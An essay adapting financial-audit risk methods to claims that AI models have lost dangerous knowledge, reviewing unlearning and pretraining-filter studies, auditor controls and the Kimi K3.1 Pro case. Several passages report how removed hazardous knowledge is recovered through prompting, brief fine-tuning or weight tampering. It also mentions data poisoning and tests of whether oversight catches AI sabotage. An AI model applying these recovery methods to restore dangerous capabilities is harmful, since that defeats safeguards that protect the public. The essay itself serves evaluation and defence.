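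Paragraph 18 may also add less protection than it seems to. It doesn't specify how much testing is enough, so an auditor can satisfy it with a brief procedure that would catch few errors. Looking up the warehouse's title, for example, would establish who owned the building but not whether it had lost value.

The IAASB also wants auditors to do more work on controls. The Public Interest Oversight Board, which supervises the IAASB, welcomes this because people expect auditors to judge whether a company's controls are robust and to identify serious weaknesses (PIOB, 2026). It also sees tests of controls as a way around the limits of direct testing. But it asks the IAASB to consider where a controls-based approach would be impractical or inefficient. For instance, a company with a single bookkeeper can't divide duties, so its auditor may learn more by checking the figures.

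To compensate for the lost minimum, the IAASB proposes a "stand-back" evaluation, in which the auditor checks whether the evidence from her further procedures is enough for the risks she assessed. Under the draft, she also must not favour evidence that supports the company's figures or exclude evidence that contradicts them. These requirements might catch an obvious gap in her work, but they protect less well against a mistaken risk assessment, because she would be reviewing evidence she chose on the basis of that assessment.

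### Objections to relying on controls alone

AUASB staff raised this problem in a paper for the board's March 2026 meeting, warning that risk assessments "may not be perfect and controls can fail" and that the proposal would differ from US rules (AUASB, 2026). The *Minutes of the 173rd Meeting of the Auditing and Assurance Standards Board* (2026) record that most members did not support removing the requirement.

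When AUASB members discussed relying on tests of controls alone in June, some supported the option in certain circumstances, while others considered direct testing of all relevant assertions fundamental to an audit (AUASB, *Minutes of the 176th Meeting of the Auditing and Assurance Standards Board*, 2026).

The staff's objection is strong because a direct test can reveal that the risk assessment was wrong. Suppose auditors rely on controls alone for 1,000 assertions, assessing each at an inherent risk of 25 percent and a control risk of 20 percent. If every assessment is right, 50 material errors remain. If 100 of the assertions really have an inherent risk of 50 percent and a control risk of 60 percent, 30 errors remain in those 100 and 45 in the other 900, for a total of 75.

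A direct test that missed 40 percent of these errors would reduce the total to 30 and give the auditors 45 unexpected errors to investigate, which could lead them to other assertions they had misjudged. Without direct tests, they might not learn of their mistake until after the company failed.

The three conditions don't remove this weakness, because the auditor decides whether each is met. Her judgements of inherent risk and control risk may not be separate safeguards either. Messier and Austen found that auditors tend to rate the two risks high or low together. That can be reasonable, since honest and competent managers may reduce both. But an auditor who thinks too well of the managers may underestimate both risks and wrongly conclude that she can do without direct tests.

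The strength of the objection also depends on how rigorously auditors would have to test the controls. The draft that the AUASB staff reviewed in March required auditors to test controls in the current period if they planned to rely on controls alone. In other cases, it kept the international practice of sometimes letting auditors use evidence from earlier audits, provided they retest each control at least every three years. The PCAOB expects some new evidence every year.

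The March draft was also fairly flexible when a test of controls found deviations. The auditor could decide that the evidence still supported her original view, or test more instances before deciding. She would have to raise control risk and change her direct tests only if she still lacked support. The staff supported this approach, and an isolated deviation often has an innocent explanation. But an auditor who extends a sample only after a bad result makes it easier for a poor control to pass, and if she plans no direct tests, she has less chance of discovering that mistake later.

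The staff also described a more lenient rule for indirect controls, which support other controls without stopping errors themselves. At the wholesaler, restrictions on who can change the invoicing program are an indirect control. If the restrictions were too loose but the auditor establishes that nobody changed the program all year, the automatic matching may still have worked. This is sensible as long as her evidence doesn't come from a log that people with access to the program could have edited.

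### Forged evidence and the wider package

An auditor who relies on controls still depends on the company's documents, so the IAASB's proposed changes to its standard on audit evidence would affect her too. She would have to evaluate whether information is relevant and reliable, while the current standard only requires her to consider this. The AUASB lists five attributes of reliable information: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. The auditor would decide which ones matter for a particular test, then either test the controls over the information or check it another way.

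The board also plans to delete wording from another standard that lets auditors accept records as genuine unless they have reason to think otherwise. The PIOB notes that in several major recent scandals, auditors failed to deal with falsified documents. Auditors still wouldn't have to consider the authenticity of every document under the proposal. But the wholesaler's auditor could hardly ignore the authenticity of the shipping records, since a forged one could fool both the clerk and her.

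These changes would increase the work in some audits, while removing paragraph 18 would reduce it in others. The XRB expects more consistent audits and clearer judgements about evidence, but also costs for training, new methods and documentation. It warns that the change could cost small firms proportionately more.

In its work plan, the IAASB (2026) aims to complete the final standards in the fourth quarter of 2027. They would apply to financial periods starting at least about 18 months after approval, so a company with a calendar financial year would probably first be audited under them for 2030. The PIOB says that the IAASB also considered keeping or modifying paragraph 18, and has urged the IAASB to listen to regulators, among others, before deciding.

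### What auditors do with the choice

Auditors who are allowed to rely on controls won't necessarily do so. In its comments on an earlier draft of ISA 315, the Institute of Public Accountants, an Australian professional body, complained that auditing was biased towards direct tests. It linked this partly to auditors' reluctance to spend scarce fees on documentation. That reluctance is understandable, because testing a control can take more work than it saves.

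Large firms can also set stricter minimums than the equation or the rules require. One firm in Christensen and colleagues' survey required teams to test at least 25 revenue items. A fixed minimum protects the firm if a team has judged a client too favourably, but 25 items may give little protection against an error confined to a small part of the account.

Regulators' inspections provide another kind of evidence, because inspectors read the auditor's files and judge whether she had enough evidence for her opinion. They can find that she relied on a control without testing whether it worked, or that she reduced her direct tests more than her evidence justified. The PIOB wants the IAASB to ask regulators what their inspectors have found about auditors who rely too much on technology or on companies' general IT controls.

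A serious deficiency of this kind doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. If the wholesaler's auditor tested no sales at all, she failed to do her job even if every sale was genuine. If a forged shipping record fooled her, her file could still satisfy an inspector. Inspection results therefore measure how well auditors support their opinions, not how often those opinions are wrong. They also don't show the failure rate for all audits, because regulators choose many of the audits they inspect for their higher risk. If the deficiency rate falls from one year to the next, auditors may have improved, or inspectors may have looked at easier audits or applied a different standard.

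## What the terms mean when the claim is that a model has lost dangerous knowledge

Inspectors can judge a financial audit because auditors already agree on what a sale and a misstatement are, but nobody has settled the equivalents for an AI model. Suppose, as before, that a developer tells a regulator that its new model can't help with a certain class of weapon. Before the regulator's auditor can use the audit risk equation, she has to decide which claim she is testing, what she is sampling from and how much error she can accept. No published work appears to apply the equation to unlearning, so the definitions in this section are a proposal and their limits are illustrative.

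### Why no auditor can confirm that knowledge is gone

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) precisely defines the strongest version of the claim. For example, if a developer has removed a model's knowledge of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, the model's weights should be the same, apart from random variation in training, as they would have been if the true answer were the other year. In symbols, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning process, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If it is zero, nobody could learn anything about the answer from the weights after unlearning, by any method.

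An auditor can refute the claim that a model has lost dangerous knowledge by recovering that knowledge, but failing to recover it doesn't confirm the claim, because she may have used the wrong method. Deeb and Roger accept that their own test has this limit, since a model that stored each fact in a different hidden place might pass it. An auditor also can't try every possible prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are more possible prompts of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe.

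The claim also has no tolerable rate. It is like claiming that none of the wholesaler's 20,000 invoices is false, which no sample could establish.

### A claim that an auditor can test

A usable assertion states how hard someone may try and how much they may get:

*The released model, after a stated amount of prompting or further training, correctly answers no more than a stated share of a defined set of dangerous questions, beyond what guessing would achieve.*

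For the weapon claim, the amount might be further training that uses up to $100 of computing, the share might be 5 percent, and the set might be 2,000 questions that specialists wrote and kept secret.

The assertion needs a limit on effort because, with enough data and computing power, someone could teach the subject to any model. The developer should also specify what material that person may use. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes hints in the prompt, retraining on material like the forget set, and retraining on different but related material. A model might withstand one of these and fail under another. In the extreme case the prompt contains the answer, and a developer who wants to exclude this case has to state that in the assertion. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that models never trained on dangerous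 biology texts could still answer questions about a paper when its abstract was in the prompt.

Guessing matters because many tests are multiple choice. With four options, a model that knows nothing scores 25 percent. If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of s means it knows (s − 0.25) / 0.75 of the answers. A score of 57 percent then corresponds to knowing 43 percent.

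Even this correction can mislead. Researchers often use WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions that specialists wrote as a harmless stand-in for knowledge useful for making biological weapons. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, so a model that used this trick but knew no biology would still appear to know 28 percent of the answers after the correction. They removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions.

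### What to sample from

Questions are the nearest equivalent of invoices. An auditor can number the questions and draw some at random, so the sample-size formula applies to the list. But the list, like a sales ledger, can be incomplete. If the specialists overlooked a route to the weapon, no sample from their list will include it. Questions may also be the wrong kind of test for a model that carries out tasks. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in such models, points out that many removal methods assume that answers to held-out questions are enough to show whether knowledge remains.

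An auditor would be mistaken to instead treat recovery methods as her population and report how many succeed, because attackers don't pick a method at random. If ten methods recover nothing and an eleventh recovers everything, the model has failed, even though the error rate is only 9 percent. Recovery methods also overlap. Che and colleagues tried 11 of them on 65 models and found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how well they worked. Eleven failed attacks are therefore weaker evidence than eleven unrelated tests would be.

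Model versions are a poor population too. A developer may save dozens of versions during training, but the public gets only the released one, and good results on the others don't show that it is safe. Later changes can also disable a safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues trained some models further on ordinary encyclopedia text, as a customer might for innocent reasons. A safeguard added after training quickly stopped working, but models whose training data had been filtered did no better on dangerous questions than before.

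The auditor should therefore sample questions, test one version at a time, and apply every recovery method that the assertion allows. For multiple-choice questions she should report the result of the single best method. If she counted a question as recovered whenever any of 11 methods got it right, a model that guessed at random each time would appear to know 96 percent of the answers. Questions that need a written answer largely avoid this problem.

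### When one answer is a material error

The wholesaler's auditor can ignore a single false sale of $10,000 because it barely changes the total of $40 million. But if someone has worked out every step of making a weapon except one, a model that supplies the missing step has done serious harm, even if it fails the other 1,999 questions. This harm is also harder to undo than an error in a company's accounts, because a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies.

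Not every correct answer is material. Many WMDP-Bio questions concern facts that a biology student might know, and a model will get some right by luck. A limit of zero correct answers would fail nearly every model, including harmless ones. The auditor could instead measure how much further a novice gets with the model than with a search engine. This would measure the harm more directly, but it requires experiments with people, which she could not repeat for every version of the model and every method of recovering the knowledge.

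A workable compromise has two limits. Specialists mark the few questions whose answers would remove a real obstacle, and the auditor asks all of them and accepts no correct answer that luck can't explain. She samples the remaining questions and accepts such answers to up to 5 percent of them. A material error means that the model exceeds either limit. Financial auditors similarly examine every item larger than the tolerable misstatement and sample the others. This approach depends heavily on the specialists' judgement, because a question they wrongly mark as ordinary gets the looser limit.

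### The remaining terms

| Audit term | Counterpart for a model | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | Chance that the removal method leaves too much residual knowledge, before the developer's checks | The method is itself a safeguard |
| Control risk | Chance that the developer's checks fail to catch the excess | Developer and auditor may use the same public questions |
| Deviation | A case where staff did not carry out a procedure as prescribed, such as a batch of documents that skipped the filter | One missed document may matter more than a thousand others |
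| Analytical procedures risk | Chance that indirect evidence, such as a comparison with similar models, misses the excess | Few good comparisons exist |
| Test-of-details risk | Chance that the sample of questions misses the excess | Covers only the listed questions and the recovery methods tried |
| Posterior risk | Chance that too much knowledge remains although the model passed | Depends heavily on the estimate of inherent risk |

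Inherent risk is the term that fits least well. For a capable model trained on text from across the internet, with no attempt at removal, it would be close to 100 percent for almost any dangerous subject, and the auditor could learn nothing from it about the developer's choice of method. She can instead count a filter or an unlearning method as part of inherent risk, as Leslie did with preventive controls, but then she can't also use it to lower control risk.

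With that definition, she can estimate inherent risk from experiments on how much knowledge each method leaves behind.

### Removing knowledge after training

Many researchers compare other unlearning methods against representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). RMU scrambles a trained model's internal activity when the model processes forget-set text and tries to preserve that activity on other text.

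Deeb and Roger tested whether such methods delete facts or hide them. They had models unlearn sets of largely unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events, then retrained the models on four-fifths of those facts and tested them on the remaining fifth, 157 questions. Learning the year of one event shouldn't teach a model the year of another, so if a model recovered facts it wasn't retrained on, they had still been in its weights. For facts learned in the original training, the unlearned models regained at least 88 percent of the original model's accuracy on the test questions, as long as the unlearning had left their other abilities largely intact.

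The 88 percent recovery rate includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70 percent on four-option questions, a model that answered at random would have a recovery rate of 36 percent, and one with a rate of 88 percent would retain about four-fifths of the original's knowledge. Deeb and Roger's results still suggest that most of the information was hidden.

The result was different for invented birthdays that the model had learned shortly before unlearning. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35 percent, which is not far above guessing. Many unlearning studies use facts added this way because they are easy to control, but such facts may make a method look safer than it is for knowledge from the original training.

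Che and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on Meta's Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights. The original model scored 70 percent on WMDP-Bio, and the unlearned versions scored between 24 and 32 percent, close to guessing. The researchers then tried to recover the knowledge by prompting and by tampering, which means changing the model's weights or its internal activity. This table gives the best result of each approach, with the share of answers known after correcting for guesses:

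| Unlearning method | Score after prompting | Share known | Score after tampering | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 27% | 3% | 67% | 56% |
| RMU | 34% | 12% | 57% | 43% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 39% | 19% | 64% | 52% |
| Representation noising | 30% | 7% | 65% | 53% |
| Erasure of language memory | 38% | 17% | 71% | 61% |
| Representation rerouting | 28% | 4% | 66% | 55% |
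| Tamper attack resistance | 29% | 5.3% | 36% | 15% |
| Activation projection | 32% | 9% | 64% | 52% |

With a limit of 5 percent, six of the eight methods fail after prompting alone, though one of them, tamper attack resistance, misses the limit only narrowly. All eight fail after tampering, which involved little further training, at most 16 steps and 128 examples. The most resistant method also badly damaged the model, which scored 1.2 out of 10 for its open-ended answers, compared with 7.8 for the original.

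These results matter even for a developer that keeps its weights secret. On 64 of the 65 models, further training recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompting method. This was still true of 60 of the models when the UK AI Security Institute tried private prompting methods that most of the researchers had not seen. An auditor with access to the weights can therefore use the amount that further training recovers as a cautious estimate of what prompts she hasn't thought of might recover.

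Someone may not need text about the dangerous subject to restore a model's knowledge of it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a case in which training on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities of a model unlearned with RMU. Another approach left the weights unchanged and brought the model's score on the biology questions to 64.7 percent, compared with 64.4 percent before unlearning.

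Newer methods make recovery harder. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) presents one that leaves models with much lower scores on cybersecurity questions after an attack. *BLADE* (2026) presents another, which in one test scored 0.97 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained ability, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. But both methods did worse when the researchers trained the models again on the forget set.

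*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. It retrained unlearned models on a tenth of the forget set, and one version stayed close to a model that had never trained on the material. An attacker with more of the forget set, or more time, might do better, so the result supports a lower inherent risk only if the assertion is limited to attackers who make a similarly small effort.

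### Measuring what remains without asking questions

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) looks directly for traces of deleted material. It uses simple classifiers trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether a text belonged to the forget set, the material the model was meant to unlearn. It defines residual knowledge as the information about forget-set membership that the model still shares with its original version, measured in bits. If half the texts come from the forget set, the maximum is 1 bit.

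The forget set consisted of facts about fictitious authors. In a Llama model, 0.41 bits remained after gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the forget set badly, and 0.08 bits remained after RMU. A model retrained from scratch without the material had 0.002 bits, so the measure falls almost to zero when a model never learned the material.

Models with more residual knowledge were also easier to attack. Across three families of models, residual knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.71 with the success of further training, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard test of whether a model has seen a text before. A correlation of 0.60 accounts for 36 percent of the variation, so measuring residual knowledge gives a useful warning but is a poor substitute for attacking the model.

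A low estimate is particularly hard to interpret. RMU left the fewest bits in this study, yet Che and colleagues recovered a great deal of knowledge from models unlearned with it. Deeb and Roger also found that facts taught just before unlearning were easier to recover after RMU than after gradient-based methods, the reverse of Goel and colleagues' ranking. The estimate is also only a lower bound, so a high one is a reason to reject a developer's claim, but a low one is not enough to accept it.

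Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, asked whether one can distinguish an unlearned model from one that was never trained on the deleted data. In each run they added half of the candidate examples to the training data, trained a model, and applied unlearning to the added examples. They then used the finished model to guess which candidates had been added. After perfect unlearning, about half the guesses should be right.

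They used the number of correct guesses to calculate a lower bound on ε (epsilon), which limits how much the two models can differ. No result can be more than e^ε times as likely with one model as with the other. An ε of zero allows no difference, while an ε of 5 allows a result to be up to 148 times as likely.

Some unlearning methods come with a mathematical guarantee about ε. For one of these, model clipping, the lower bound on ε was about zero in every setting. On a small image model, two methods without guarantees had lower bounds of about 80. A third method had a lower bound of 142.5. It has a guarantee for simpler models, but the image model didn't meet the guarantee's conditions. An auditor who relied on that guarantee without checking its conditions would have been badly wrong about ε.

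The good results need the same caution. The bound for model clipping stayed near zero even when the guarantee allowed an ε of 100,000, which permits almost any difference, so the test may have been too weak to detect a difference. The experiments also used only small models of images and of Shakespeare's text. Gradient ascent, one of the methods with a bound of about 80 on images, had a bound of only 0.17 on the text, so an auditor can't assume that a rating from one setting applies in another.

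Even a perfect guarantee of this kind would not prove the weapon claim, because it covers only the deleted documents, not the subject they discuss. If other documents teach the same fact, a model retrained without the deleted ones would still know it, so the two models could be indistinguishable and equally dangerous.

### Filtering before training

Filtering training data has an advantage, because knowledge a model never acquired can't remain hidden in it. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of text. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology, which made up about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models performed at chance level on biology questions without answer options, and did as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects.

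The researchers then trained the models further on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific papers, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after the initial training. But none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood further training together with a prompt that contained the relevant passage.

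Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a training run like the one that overcame this resistance would cost about $50 in computing at current prices. O'Brien and colleagues had already argued that the main obstacle could be good training material, since the WMDP questions and texts had cost more than $200,000 to produce. This is plausible where the dangerous knowledge is scattered or secret, but much less so where the removed material is public and easy to find, because then anyone can put it back.

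Maiwald and colleagues studied such a case. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights to predict the structure and behaviour of proteins, and left viral proteins out of the training data. The largest models lost the most ability on viral proteins and almost none on others. Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost ability, and cost $47 to $79 in the most expensive case.

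More precise filters work better. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and training models with up to 1.8 billion weights. In the largest model, removing words and phrases reduced medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training computing would have, compared with about 30-fold for removing documents. But the 7,000-fold figure measures how little the model knew at first, not how hard it was to teach. Restoring its medical ability took 13 times as much text as restoring that of a model unlearned with RMU, while a document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much as the RMU model.

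Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went a step further. While training a model on filtered text, they regularly also trained it to predict some of the removed medical documents badly, a technique they call suppression. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. These are the results for their largest models, with about 1 billion weights:

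| Method | Tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Word and phrase filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

The advantage of suppression grew with model size, from 3 times the tokens in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. But every model reached the target, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 percent of the tokens used in the model's original training.

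It is also far less than the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used. Much of the difference probably comes from what each team counted as recovery. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, but it needs the fact itself to answer a specialist question. An auditor comparing two developers' figures for the amount of training needed for recovery should first check that both measured the same kind of recovery.

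There is little public evidence on the largest models. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). The company cut hacking data before it released the weights and says the model rivals the leading US models at coding, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Hacking may be unusually hard to filter out because it draws on general programming skill, which the developer wants to keep. Knowledge that depends on a few specialised documents should be easier to remove.

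### A rating for inherent risk

The ranges below are judgements, not measurements. They estimate the chance that a model would exceed the 5 percent limit in the illustrative assertion if the developer checked nothing after applying the method.

| Removal method | Prompting only | Further training costing up to $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 40–90% | 90–100% |
| Filtering before training | 30–80% | 70–100% |
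| Filtering with suppression | 30–80% | 70–100% |

The first range for unlearning starts from Che and colleagues' eight methods. After prompting, six exceed a 5 percent limit and three exceed a 10 percent limit. The top of the range is higher than six in eight because a determined attacker would try more prompts than the researchers did. After further training, all eight methods exceed both limits. A few newer methods may do better, but mostly in tests that use little retraining or recently taught facts.

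The ranges for filtering are wide because subjects differ. An auditor might choose the lower end for a narrow body of facts that appears in few documents and would be hard for an attacker to collect. She should choose the upper end for a general skill like hacking, or for material that anyone can download. If the assertion allows relevant documents in the user's prompt, she should set inherent risk for filtering alone at 100 percent. Suppression gets no extra credit for now, because an attacker who needs twenty times a very small effort still needs little effort, and nobody has tested suppression on a large model or on actually dangerous knowledge. She should also rate unlearning with a mathematical guarantee at 100 percent, because there is no evidence from large language models to support a lower rating.

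At these levels, the auditor needs the posterior formula instead of the plain audit risk equation. If the model's weights are public, she should usually expect the claim to be false and follow Kinney's advice to estimate the size of the error. She does this by measuring how much knowledge comes back at each level of effort. A developer that keeps its weights secret and doesn't let customers train the model further can ask to be judged on the prompting column, but its claim then also depends on nobody stealing the weights.

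## Rating a developer's unlearning controls

An inherent risk rating is valid only if the developer applied its removal method properly. If some of the training documents never went through the filter, the auditor can't use a rating from experiments in which all of them did. She therefore tests the controls on how the developer chose the topics, built the filter and ran the removal. If she finds that these controls failed, she puts the inherent risk rating back to 100 percent. She also tests the developer's later checks, which are meant to catch a model that retains too much dangerous knowledge. These checks determine control risk, which stays at 100 percent until she has evidence for a lower figure, as in a financial audit.

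These tests and ratings are again a proposal, and their numbers are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

### Six controls in the order of the work

| Control | Example of a deviation | How the auditor tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Define the dangerous topics | Staff drop a topic without approval | Compares the approved list with one her own specialists wrote |
| Build the forget set or filter | An engineer changes the filter's settings after their approval | Has specialists relabel a sample of documents without seeing the original labels |
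| Run the removal | A batch enters training without passing through the filter | Matches every batch in the training log to a filter record, and reruns the filter on a sample |
| Check the result with unseen tests | Someone on the removal team saw the questions | Inspects the record of who opened the questions, then repeats the tests |
| Confirm that the released weights are the tested ones | Staff change the model after its final test | Compares the released files with the tested files |
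| Approve exceptions | A model that failed a test goes out without a signed decision | Traces every failed test to a repair or a decision |

Even a subject that sounds precise, such as viruses, can be defined broadly or narrowly. Maiwald and colleagues defined six nested sets of proteins for their filters, from all viral proteins and their close relatives down to those of influenza A alone. A developer that filtered out only viruses that infect humans would leave many animal viruses in the data, even if its staff made no mistakes. The auditor's specialists should write their own list before they see the developer's, so that the developer's definition doesn't influence theirs.

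The auditor should look closely at the filter's threshold, the score above which it removes a document. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier for hazardous biology catches 98 percent of the dangerous documents, but only 44 percent of what it removes is dangerous. If the data held 100,000 dangerous documents, a filter with those rates would miss 2,000 of them and discard about 125,000 harmless ones. An engineer who wanted some of the harmless text back could raise the threshold a little. The filter would still run on every batch and leave complete records, so the auditor has to compare the threshold in the program with the approved one.

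The removal has to cover every stage of training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced its Kimi models' growing ability to exploit software flaws to security material in the general data it used midway through training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. A filter on only the first stage of training would have missed both. If the developer instead removes knowledge after training, the auditor can repeat the removal on the weights saved beforehand, using the recorded settings, and compare the results.

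Secret questions lose some of their value if the removal team can keep submitting models until one passes. Suppose a model with too much knowledge has a 10 percent chance of passing by luck. If the team submits ten such models and their results are independent, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one passes. The auditor therefore needs a record of every attempt and should count any unrecorded attempt as a deviation. She should also test the model with new questions of similar difficulty. If it scores 4 percent on the developer's test and 20 percent on hers, the developer's questions either leaked or covered too little.

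To match the released weights to the tested ones, the auditor can compute a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. This is easy when the weights are public. For models that users can reach only through the developer's servers, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes statistical signatures, which identify a model by patterns in its behaviour. The auditor needs to check the match because a developer may publish a test score before it releases the weights, or offer several versions of a model. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, it promised the weights by 4 November and released a faster version at the same time. An auditor would need evidence that the tests covered both versions and the files that Moonshot later published.

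When testing exceptions, the auditor should start from the test system's own logs and follow each failure forward. If she starts from the list of approved exceptions, she won't find a failure that nobody reported. The starting point matters just as much in a search for unrecorded sales. She should also check who signed each exception, because a manager whose bonus depends on the release date has a reason to approve it.

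### When a control works as prescribed and still fails

Moonshot's removal of hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training had only a modest effect. Baptista reports that the released model scored 81 percent on the company's in-house test, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version trained with that data. The previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3 percent, according to Constantin. The removal therefore reduced the gain over K3 by only about a sixth.

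According to Maier, the test required the model to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, given the source code, a short hint and three attempts at each flaw. An auditor who checked the removal and found that staff had deleted every item on their list could have reported no deviations, yet the model would still have succeeded at four in five tasks.

One likely reason is that hacking overlaps with general coding skill, which Moonshot kept. Another is that K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training, according to the announcement on the Kimi website. Removing data from the later training could not remove what K3 already knew.

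Whether this counts as a failure depends on the claim. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability, and it says the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. An auditor might accept that claim after comparing the models. But she would have to set control risk at 100 percent for the claim that K3.1 Pro can't help with hacking, because Moonshot's own test revealed the problem and Moonshot released the model anyway.

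An average score can hide a similar failure. In Maiwald and colleagues' largest filtered model, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations fell by an average of 0.124 on viral proteins. It fell by 0.342 for retroviruses but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. The unfiltered models predicted retroviral sequences best, so they may have had less ability to lose on the others. An auditor who saw only the average would still credit the filter with a drop in influenza knowledge that hardly happened. She should ask for results on each topic in the claim.

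Filters also target a proxy for what the developer wants to remove. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier finds text about a subject, which may differ from the text that builds an ability. For example, a chemistry exercise that never mentions weapons might teach a technique that a weapon-maker needs. The filter's cutoff can also cause trouble. In the set-up that Glarou and Jaggi describe, the filter ranks documents by how strongly they relate to the subject and removes the highest-ranked ones until they make up a chosen share of the data. Such a filter always removes its target share, even if much dangerous material ranks just below the cutoff.

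The most direct test of a filter's design is to compare models trained with and without the removal, as Moonshot did. This is expensive at full size. A developer can use small models instead, but the auditor should then expect an imprecise answer, because Rathi and Radford, as well as Maiwald and colleagues, found that the effect of filtering changes with model size.

### Controls that run only once per release

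A filter may process thousands of batches, so an auditor can sample its work, but the final test, the matching of weights and the decision to release happen only about once per model. If she finds no deviations in n releases, the 95 percent upper limit on the deviation rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That is 45 percent for 5 releases and 26 percent for 10. She would need 59 releases to bring it below 5 percent. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of one major model release about every 110 days. At that pace, 59 releases would take almost 18 years, and the staff and methods would have changed many times.

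The auditor's claim concerns one model, so she doesn't need to sample. She can inspect that model's final test from beginning to end, repeat it, and compare every released file. Past releases are useful mainly for judging what the developer does under pressure. If no model has ever failed its final test, the auditor has no evidence that a failure would delay a launch. A developer with three recorded failures, each followed by a delay and a repair, gives her better evidence than one with ten releases and no failures.

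She can also make the final test run more often by giving it models that ought to fail. For example, she could prepare 20 versions that exceed the limit, some with the knowledge only weakly removed and others trained a little more on the forbidden subject. She would mix these with versions that meet the limit, so that a test that fails every model doesn't score well, and give them all to the developer's testers without labels. If the testers catch all 20 bad versions, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on their miss rate is 14 percent. If she uses 30 bad versions and they catch them all, it is just under 10 percent.

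*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a related proposal by Chan and others to check whether a company's oversight systems would catch an AI system directed to sabotage its research. In both cases the auditor learns only about the kinds of failure that someone thought to create. Versions of the same model may also fail in similar ways, so 20 of them may provide less evidence than 20 independent tests.

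### How much a leftover document matters

An auditor may tolerate a 5 percent deviation rate in an ordinary test of controls, but a filter that misses 5 percent of 100,000 dangerous documents leaves 5,000 for the model to learn from.

The harm from missed documents depends partly on how often each fact is repeated. Suppose a filter catches 95 percent of the dangerous documents, its misses are random, and each important fact appears in 20 documents. The chance that it removes all 20 copies of a fact is 0.95^20, or 36 percent, so 64 percent of the facts stay in the training data. With a miss rate of 0.1 percent, only about 2 percent would stay. These figures overstate what a model would learn, because it won't learn every fact that appears once in its training data. Even so, a filter that catches 95 percent of the documents may remove far less than 95 percent of the knowledge.

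Shilov and colleagues tested the effect of data that a filter misses by trying to keep a small model from learning Spanish. They trained it on simple stories in English and Spanish, and varied how much of the Spanish text escaped the filter. Filtering lost much of its effect when even a small share got through. Rathi and Radford describe a similar case in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Its training documents were in English, but a few contained some French, and researchers could get it to produce basic French. Rathi and Radford also added random errors to their own medical filter, and found that even a small increase in the error rate of a fairly accurate filter makes it much less effective.

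The dangerous documents a filter misses could matter more in larger models. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which someone plants malicious documents in the training data to change a model's behaviour. The number of documents needed stays roughly constant as models grow. If the same holds for dangerous knowledge, a developer that trains on ten times as much text would need a filter with a tenth of the miss rate. The comparison is loose, though, because attackers design poisoned documents to have a strong effect, while the documents a filter misses are ordinary text.

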